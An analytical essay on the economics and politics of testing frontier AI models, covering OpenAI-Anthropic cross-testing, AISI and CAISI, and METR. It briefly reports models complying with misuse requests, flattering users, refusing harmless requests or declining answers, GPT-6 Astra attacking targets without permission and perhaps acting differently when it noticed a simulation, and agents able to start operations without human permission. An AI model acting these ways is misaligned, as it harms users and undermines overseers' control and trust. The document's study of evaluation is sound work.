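GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 performed worst on misuse. They often helped simulated users with requests about drug production or terrorist attacks, and in many cases simply asking directly was enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults, but users had to give more elaborate excuses. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most tests, and it was the only model from either company without a sycophancy problem, meaning a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It also refused harmless requests most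 often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's models in turn and found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the best of the group at following system instructions when a user tried to override them, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

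Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. OpenAI's red-teamers had found the prompts for its instruction tests by attacking OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude an advantage. Anthropic had built some of its scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses, but its text-only setup suited Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the unfamiliar tool format in about 6% of transcripts. A company's tests tend to target the faults it already knows about, which makes them unfair for ranking rivals. This is also the best argument for companies to swap tests, because a rival will test for faults that a developer may not have thought of.

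How much each side learned is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, so the exercise seems to have mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. Bowman and colleagues said that OpenAI's work had shown them limitations in Claude, and that testing OpenAI's models had exposed flaws in their own methods. Reading a rival's report can't fully replace that second benefit. The results were less embarrassing for OpenAI than they might appear, because it had already launched GPT-5 by the time they came out.

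### From a pilot to a contract

There is no public sign of a second exchange of this kind. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought that releasing test materials openly would reach more developers. It would, but developers could then use the materials without giving anything in return.

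In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a more formal, legally binding agreement. According to SBS News' *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean account of that report, lawyers had worked on the agreement early in the year, and a source did not know whether the companies had concluded it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fladgate, describes the negotiations as still under way, but this may only be a loose reading of the same story.

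Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that, under the proposed terms, each company would test the other's commercially available models and promise not to keep the other's data. The terms would not cover unreleased models, but a contract would still make access more dependable. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in August 2025, weeks before the joint results appeared, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic said at the time that it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but this depended on its goodwill.

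### Why reciprocity works better between two

Swapping tests limits free-riding because either company can stop if the other does. Suppose a serious test costs the tester $1 million and is worth $1.5 million to the company whose model is tested. If each company tests the other's model, each gains $500,000. A company that accepts a test without doing one in return gains $1.5 million, but only once, because the other company won't test its models again.

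Whether a company earns more by cheating or by testing honestly depends on how likely the companies think another round is. If that probability is *p* after every round, honest testing earns an expected total of $0.5 million ÷ (1 − *p*). This at least matches the $1.5 million from cheating once when *p* is two-thirds or more. In general, honest testing is worthwhile when *p* is at least the cost of a test divided by its value to the other side. In a one-off exchange, each company has a reason to do as little as it can. Publishing the results weakens that reason, because a thin report would embarrass the company that wrote it. This may be why both companies did thorough work in 2025 without any promise of another round.

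Adding companies raises the total cost quickly. If every developer tests every other developer's model, two developers need two sets of tests, five need 20, and eight need 56. Later tests also find less. If each company's tests would catch 40% of the flaws in a model, regardless of what the others had found, the second outside tester would catch 40% of what the first missed, or 24% of the total, and the third about 14%. If the first test is worth $1.5 million to the developer, the second is worth only $900,000, less than the $1 million the developer must spend to test its second partner's model in return. Two companies would swap tests, and neither would gain by admitting a third. The public might well want the extra tests, but the developers don't count the benefit to outsiders.

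Eight developers could cut the cost by each testing only the next one's model in a ring, which would take eight sets of tests instead of 56. But a developer whose model was tested carelessly couldn't retaliate directly, because it wouldn't be testing the careless developer's model. Somebody would have to assign the tests, check their quality and exclude developers that test carelessly. The developers would then have set up a pooled evaluation body, and would have to decide who pays for it and who runs it.

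If all eight instead pooled their findings in one report, each could free-ride on the others' testing, as Forum members can on the Forum's warnings. It would also be harder to spot a company that skimped on testing, since a test can find nothing either because the model is safe or because the tester made little effort.

Secrecy also becomes harder to maintain. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about outside evaluators carrying proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. When developers test each other's models, the evaluator is itself a rival, and each new partner is another company that might learn something useful about an unreleased product.

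### Musk's proposal for testing before release

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wants rivals to test one another's models despite these difficulties. In July 2026 he suggested that competitors should review frontier models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He repeated the idea at the All-In Summit in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with "three or four" leading Chinese companies, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He also said that xAI's competitors had not accepted the proposal.

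Under Musk's proposal, each company would give the others access to its API before a launch so that they could run their own safety tests and warn of anything worrying. According to 李's Chinese summary, *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, his main argument is that developers can't be relied on to assess their own models, because they stop seeing their own mistakes and may train models to pass familiar tests. Rivals would also be glad to find problems, while a hired evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract may soften its findings.

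However, a rival might exaggerate a fault to delay a competing product, and the accused company could retaliate by doing the same when its turn came to test. Or the companies could go easy on each other, each expecting the same treatment in return. The 2025 exchange avoided the worst of this partly because both companies had already released the models. Before a launch, a week's delay costs money and a leak reveals the company's plans.

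Musk would protect trade secrets by auditing the testers' activity logs for signs of copying. Auditors could spot a suspicious volume of questions, but they couldn't stop a rival's engineers from learning what a new model does well. He also wants companies to publish their testing tools. Smaller developers could then use them, but a developer could also train its model against the published tests before submitting it, which would weaken his case for rival testing.

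With eight or nine companies, full mutual testing would take 56 or 72 sets of tests for each round of releases. The companies would also have to trust one another despite the rivalry between the United States and China, and American firms worry that close cooperation could break antitrust law. Musk cites film ratings as proof that an industry can police itself without waiting for legislation, but American studios pay a separate board to rate their films. That is closer to a pooled evaluation body than to the mutual testing he proposes.

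## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States already have publicly funded institutes that test unreleased models, whereas Musk's plan treats government as a last resort. Public funding means that no developer has to decide whether to contribute its $4 million, as each must in the five-developer example. Developers still decide whether to give the institutes access to their models.

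### Budgets and legal standing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says it receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. According to a Greek news report, Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, the government set aside £240 million for AISI in 2025, which would last more than three years at the current rate. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which gives AISI expertise but also personal ties to companies it tests.

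Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of its record dates from its time as CAISI.

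CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Federal Budget IQ notes that Congress worded the sum as "up to" $10 million, so CAISI could receive less. IFP, a think tank, counted part of a federal loan and put the 2026 total closer to $15 million. It estimated that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million. In June 2026, NIST presented a plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the next financial year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

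Neither institute can require developers to submit models for testing. Asked in a July 2025 parliamentary question whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). CAISI's existence is less secure because it has no permanent legal standing (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, May 2026). A Senate bill would create the centre by statute, but most of its work would remain voluntary, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

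### Who sets the priorities

Politicians set the priorities of both institutes and have changed them as the politics changed. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and directed it to focus on national security and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made a similar change that June. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "pro-innovation". NIST's budget plan says that the extra money would support America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An institute with that goal has a reason to be lenient with American models even if it takes no money from their developers.

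CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days in April 2026, reportedly because White House officials disliked his links to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

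AISI has had steadier leadership and funding, but Parliament has sometimes had difficulty questioning it. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### One test, from access to publication

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The work took five months. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy did not contain a deliberately planted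 way in.

OpenAI said it gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. AISI tested it without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public version.

AISI gave each model a starting point and one goal: to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. It recorded whether the model succeeded, how long it took and how much the computing cost. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

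A typical run by the newest model cost $168, so nearly all the expense was in building the range. AISI had expected to use Zero Energy for months, but the best models beat it on their first attempt. The test can still distinguish older models from newer ones, but it can compare the danger of two successful models only by their speed and cost. Esposito and Zhang described this problem, in which models become too capable for a test and someone has to pay for a harder one.

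The results also have limits. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, and AISI switched off one of the standard Windows defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. But better tools or a human guide might have helped the models do more. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

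The prime minister received the findings before his statement on AI on 30 November, the day before publication. The NCSC also had them early enough to issue its own warning alongside AISI's report. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier, so customers were using it before they could read the results. AISI published the report itself, but it is unclear from public accounts whether OpenAI saw a draft or could ask for cuts. A developer could reasonably have the right to remove technical details that would help attackers, but letting it remove an embarrassing conclusion would make the report much less useful to the public.

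AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before launch and published its report weeks after launch, in September. This time it tested whether the model would attack targets without permission. The model sometimes did, and more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

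### What developers get in return

Developers have said little in public about why they take part. When Microsoft signed with CAISI in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, explained that CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complemented the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Google, which signed at the same time, declined to comment further.

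By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It can test in classified settings and draw on specialists from across government. A biosecurity or weapons specialist with a security clearance can compare a model's answers with secret information that a developer's own staff usually can't see. The institute can't publish this knowledge as a method for everyone to copy, so a developer that doesn't take part goes without it. This makes classified expertise one of the more convincing selective incentives for taking part.

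Both governments also present testing as a way for developers to learn of faults early. In DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described it as finding weaknesses and fixing them before wide use. The department said in the same release that AISI's red-teamers needed minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak in one generation of models but several hours in a later one. AISI's testing may have helped, but developers were also working on their safeguards, so the improvement doesn't show how much AISI contributed.

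The companies probably also wanted good standing with government, though this is an inference. Tom's Hardware noted that the three May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering compulsory reviews before release. The companies may have hoped that volunteering would prevent a stricter rule. The timing is only suggestive, because the negotiations presumably began well before the reports, and the agreements also fulfilled a pledge the administration had made the previous July.

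This goodwill may do little to protect a company from punishment by another part of the government over a different issue. Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024, but in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons.

OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may well find the tests useful, and if so, it also has good reason to prefer that taxpayers pay for them.

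### Access depends on permission

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to work with the US institute in 2024, and later renegotiated their agreements to suit the Trump administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Meta and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, were not among these five. The three companies that signed in 2026 suffered no obvious penalty for waiting, and they could read whatever the institute had published in the meantime.

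Britain had less trouble at first. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it beforehand. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States.

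Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relayed a Politico story. An unnamed official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first. According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a fuller Greek account of the same story, the request left the companies to choose between cutting off AISI and annoying the White House.

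AISI could do little about it because its agreements were voluntary. Narayan lobbied Washington instead, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The administration had withdrawn its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether the access would last, he said a country using other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

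The earlier figures for mutual testing help explain why a developer might skip a second institute even without political pressure. Suppose a government test is worth $1.5 million to a developer, and opening the model to the testers costs it $1 million in staff time, delay and risk of leaks. The developer gains $500,000 from the first test. If that test catches 40% of the model's flaws, a second institute of equal skill has only 60% as much left to find, so its test is worth $900,000, which is less than the cost of access. AISI would then have to offer something CAISI doesn't, such as different tests or goodwill from the British government. A White House request to stay away gives the developer another reason to refuse.

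A bigger budget can help AISI provide better tests, but it doesn't guarantee access. British taxpayers spend about eight times as much on their institute as American taxpayers spend on theirs, yet in September American officials could still disrupt AISI's access with a request to two companies.

### Models that anyone can download

An institute doesn't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and run the model privately. Testers can also try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't cut off their access or decide which questions they ask.

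CAISI used this freedom to evaluate models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. In a letter released in June, the American senator Ted Budd praised these reports for comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). DeepSeek therefore got an outside assessment without requesting or paying for it, and it can use the published findings to fix its models.

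Testing an open model after its release comes too late to prevent that release. If CAISI found a dangerous ability, DeepSeek could publish a safer version, but people who had downloaded the first one would still have it. Readers also have reason to check CAISI's comparisons against other tests, since the centre's aims include helping American companies beat foreign ones. Open weights make such checks easier, because a university in another country can download the same model and repeat the tests.

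### Results that stay inside government

Budd wrote his letter because of reports that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He asked officials to let publication continue where possible. ABC News reported that publication had not resumed by November.

Other parts of the American system have also become more secretive. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had not released the text by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*),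 and it later refused to hand over key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Officials have good reasons to keep some findings secret, especially a working method of attack. Secrecy may also strengthen the incentive to take part, since a developer that cooperates could learn things that a free-rider can't look up. But taxpayers are paying for results that hospitals, banks and other buyers of AI systems can't use. If officials publish nothing, outsiders also can't check whether those officials have treated an embarrassing result fairly.

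### Free-riding between governments

Governments can free-ride on one another much as developers do. In April 2026, after AISI tested Mythos, the UK government sent business leaders an open letter warning that the model was far better at cyberattacks than any AISI had assessed before. The NCSC's December advice was also public, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* summarised it, including the recommendation to disconnect old systems that nobody can monitor or repair. A company in Canada or Japan can follow this advice, although British taxpayers paid for the test. AISI also gives away much of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect.

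Britain nevertheless has reasons to pay. Its ministers and security agencies see findings early, and AISI gives the country a part in international negotiations that it might otherwise lack, since it has no major AI developer of its own. Successive governments have said they want this influence. By Olson's rule for a privileged group, if AISI's work were worth £1 billion a year to the world, Britain would gain from spending £66 million a year on it, even as the only funder, as long as it received more than 6.6% of the value.

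The United States has most of the leading developers and the best access to their models, but it spends much less than Britain on its institute, CAISI. It could be relying partly on British work. More likely, CAISI's budget is small because Congress and the White House have disagreed about its purpose, and because security agencies with their own budgets now do some of the testing. CAISI's $10 million therefore understates what the federal government spends on testing.

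Since December 2025 AISI has coordinated the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government institutes try to share some of the work. Its ten members include the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The network aims to improve the science of evaluation, so its main product is testing methods, which non-members can also use once they are public.

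The network could save its members from each designing the same tests, but it does not give Kenya or Canada an unreleased model to run them on. A member may contribute little because it lacks access or specialists. The American request in September also showed that a government with influence over developers can turn early access into a club good. Examining models first gives the United States time to repair its own systems before other countries know what the models can do.

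### NIST's consortium

NIST also runs a much larger group, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which develops guidance on AI testing and measurement. NIST announced the consortium in November 2023, and more than 280 organisations joined, according to a NIST notice. Members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as non-profits and state and local governments, MeriTalk reported.

According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*, an organisation can join if it has expertise, products, data or models to contribute. It signs a cooperative research agreement with NIST, which must name everyone who will take part, even informally. VentureBeat reported that members also paid $1,000 a year when the consortium began. MLCommons charges large companies $90,000. If the NIST fee returned 30 cents on the dollar, as in the five-developer example, a member would need another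 $700 of private benefit to make it worthwhile, and a few useful conversations with NIST's staff might provide that. Members spend more on employees' time, which they can limit by sending fewer people.

In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "Safety" from the name, and invited new members. The group now focuses on measurement, innovation and AI adoption, and promotes technology developed in the United States. Existing members don't have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the new scope. NIST planned to review new applicants about twice a year, starting that June.

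The consortium works through six task groups. One is preparing an early draft on how to test and validate AI systems, and another deals with labelling data about AI risks, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). This kind of work is also useful to companies that never joined. Joining gives members a chance to shape guidance that customers and regulators may later adopt, and that influence could grow if the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning shares work with CAISI. Because members can contribute expertise or data, a developer can help write the guidance on testing without submitting a model for a test.

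## METR and other evaluators funded by donations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that tests advanced AI systems and studies whether their developers are on course to lose control of them. Unlike the British and American institutes, which taxpayers fund, METR runs almost entirely on donations. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so no developer can punish it by cancelling a contract, but every developer can use its work without paying for it.

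### Where METR's money comes from

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit run by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, and became independent in 2023. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. In October 2024 the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for Canary, a project in which METR and RAND develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

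METR's tax filing for 2024 shows total contributions of $13.6 million. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that METR had announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its income has clearly grown, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures, because the filing covers one year and donors may pay a commitment over several. If METR spends the $71 million over three years, it will have nearly $24 million a year, more than twice CAISI's $10 million.

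METR's named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation also support the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. The British government also funds METR through AISI. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

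METR has never accepted money from an AI company. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In an earlier post on an effective altruism forum, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The current rule is stricter, which makes sense because an employee who owns shares in a developer can lose money if METR publishes a damaging report. It's less clear how the rule applies to pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, whose managers choose where to send money from many donors.

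Developers contribute in kind by giving METR access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text that companies use to measure and price model use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so its everyday work depends partly on gifts from the companies it studies. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay to use public models if a developer withdrew free access, but it probably couldn't replace access to unreleased ones.

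CNBC lists METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among a handful of small evaluators, most of them non-profits. Apollo has kept less distance from developers' money than METR because it accepted a grant from the AI Safety Fund, though no developer was paying for a verdict on its own model. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, relies on investors. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. Its investors will want it to sell something, so this funding suits tests that banks or law firms would buy, while donors can pay for tests that have no obvious customer.

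### From confidential pilots to published reports

In its first work with developers, in 2023, METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under non-disclosure agreements that barred its staff from telling anyone outside the companies what they had found. The staff did not get the final version of GPT-4, and they could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further to see what it could do with more effort. METR later wrote that nobody should think it had audited either model, and that the pilot tests had not provided meaningful oversight.

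Some later agreements let METR publish its findings but required it to submit certain reports to the company for review and approval. METR also relied heavily on two developers. Of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists up to September 2026, 12 were partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, and METR wrote them without the companies' involvement.

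In early 2026 METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a single assessment. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models at the time, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast the technology was improving. OpenAI and Anthropic had given each other much less access in their 2025 exchange, which covered only released models. METR is probably easier to trust with such material because it is a non-profit and doesn't sell a competing product.

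METR examined the companies between 16 February and 16 March and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made those operations hard to shut down.

The assessment covered each company as a whole and was not tied to a product launch. Some evaluators think this is better because a developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before customers see it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If he is right, evaluators need access throughout a model's development, which takes more of their time and more cooperation from developers than a test just before launch.

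### What the four companies could control

METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

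Companies could remove confidential information about themselves or have METR present it anonymously. METR promised to tell readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it reported no such redactions beyond those noted in the text. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that it had left out some interesting supporting details without mentioning the omission. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment about what was left out, but they no longer depend on the developer to allow an unfavourable conclusion.

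Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could also leave for any reason without public notice. This could make the results misleading. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading embarrassing private reports, the public would have seen only four participants. There is no sign that this happened, and the four that stayed accepted an unflattering conclusion. But the option to leave unannounced makes it harder to draw conclusions from which companies appear in the report, because an absent company might have refused to join, not been invited, or left partway through.

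The absent companies include xAI, every Chinese developer, and two members of the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft and Amazon. Some have worked with METR in other ways. Amazon took part in earlier risk assessment pilots, and METR names xAI among the companies that have supplied access and tokens.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capability or safety. This probably made them easier to recruit, since none had to fear being ranked last. It also reduced the reward for being careful, because a bank choosing between two developers can't use the report to find the one with better safeguards. The participants' main private benefits were a confidential report on their own weaknesses and public credit for taking part.

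METR had tentatively planned a second exercise for late 2026 and ran it from August to October. A regular series makes silent withdrawal harder, because a company that appears in one report but not the next will face questions. METR also wants clearer standards for what developers must disclose to the assessor and to the public. In its proposal for future work, METR asks for evidence on three subjects: how a company analyses misbehaviour by its own AI systems, whether those systems could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. A fixed list would help readers notice when a company had refused to answer.

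### How much testing outsiders do

METR is prominent partly because few other organisations do similar work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws partly on its authors' experience, describes the field as a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. The few developers that take part do so voluntarily.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, tried to measure how much testing outsiders do and trace who funds it. The study collected 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and their results, and matched each evaluation to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

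The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Much of the funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Compared with what chance alone would produce, the funding was significantly more concentrated.

The concentration of funding makes the field fragile. If one large donor changed its mind, that could affect several evaluators at once, and the developers that rely on their tests. If donors shared the same preferences, a whole category of harm could also go without outside testing. The concentration doesn't prove that funders influence results, and it may only mean that few foundations understand the subject well enough to pay for it.

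The study could trace only what evaluators and funders disclose. An evaluator that keeps a developer's payment secret will look more independent than it is, so the true share of developer money may be higher. Counting evaluations also gives a quick run of a standard benchmark the same weight as a month of expert investigation. Developers write the system cards and may leave out work they didn't invite, which a count based on those cards alone would miss. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggests the scale of that gap. It examined 186 of developers' own release reports and 248 outside sources, covering subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

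### Can METR be independent without a right of access?

METR's finances protect it from some pressure, but a developer can still end its access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company, because it lacks independence and staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. A reader's comment beneath the Frontier Risk Report's summary likewise argued that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

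METR concedes much of this. It wrote that its dependence on good working relationships with companies affected both the option to leave silently and its judgment about which redactions to contest. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim, but only when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions and describes the exercise as a pilot not designed to provide robust accountability.

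This candour makes the report more useful because readers know where to be cautious, but it doesn't remove the pressure. OpenAI kept working with METR after the report and asked two METR employees to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, so a gloomy conclusion about the whole industry evidently didn't end the relationship. Sharp public criticism of one company would test such a relationship more, but the pilot's rules made that criticism unlikely.

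Access alone also doesn't let an evaluator check everything a company tells it. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. In the first review, METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and it warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the process. Government inspectors with a legal right to documents would rely less on that assumption.

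Developers have reasons to be cautious about access, since a small non-profit has to protect secrets that would interest rival companies and foreign governments. METR keeps developers' confidential information in separate compartments. Only the researchers directly involved know about a given unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, expects tighter security requirements to make outside access even harder. It has called for better rules for access and better technical infrastructure, though donors who pay for the infrastructure can't compel developers to use it.

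Developers can benefit from the access they grant evaluators, even when the results are alarming. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers choose whom to admit and which findings to feature in their system cards. A report that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. Leicht worries that evaluators will start to look like part of the developers' publicity, which would make politicians less willing to base policy on their findings. METR's refusal of payment partly addresses this concern, but METR can't control how a company uses a published result.

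### Donors, colleagues and friends

Other critics object to METR's ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has given much attention to the dangers of AI. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* describes three of METR's funders as closely linked to the movement: Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also notes that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in effective altruism, but adds that this doesn't mean the Amodeis fund METR.

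These links could bias METR in either direction. Donors who fear catastrophe might favour researchers who expect one, while friendships with people at Anthropic might make METR's staff too trusting of that company. METR says in *Why donate?* that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Many of its named donors, including Pew and Packard, don't have the same ties to the movement, but a list of names doesn't show how much of the money comes from them.

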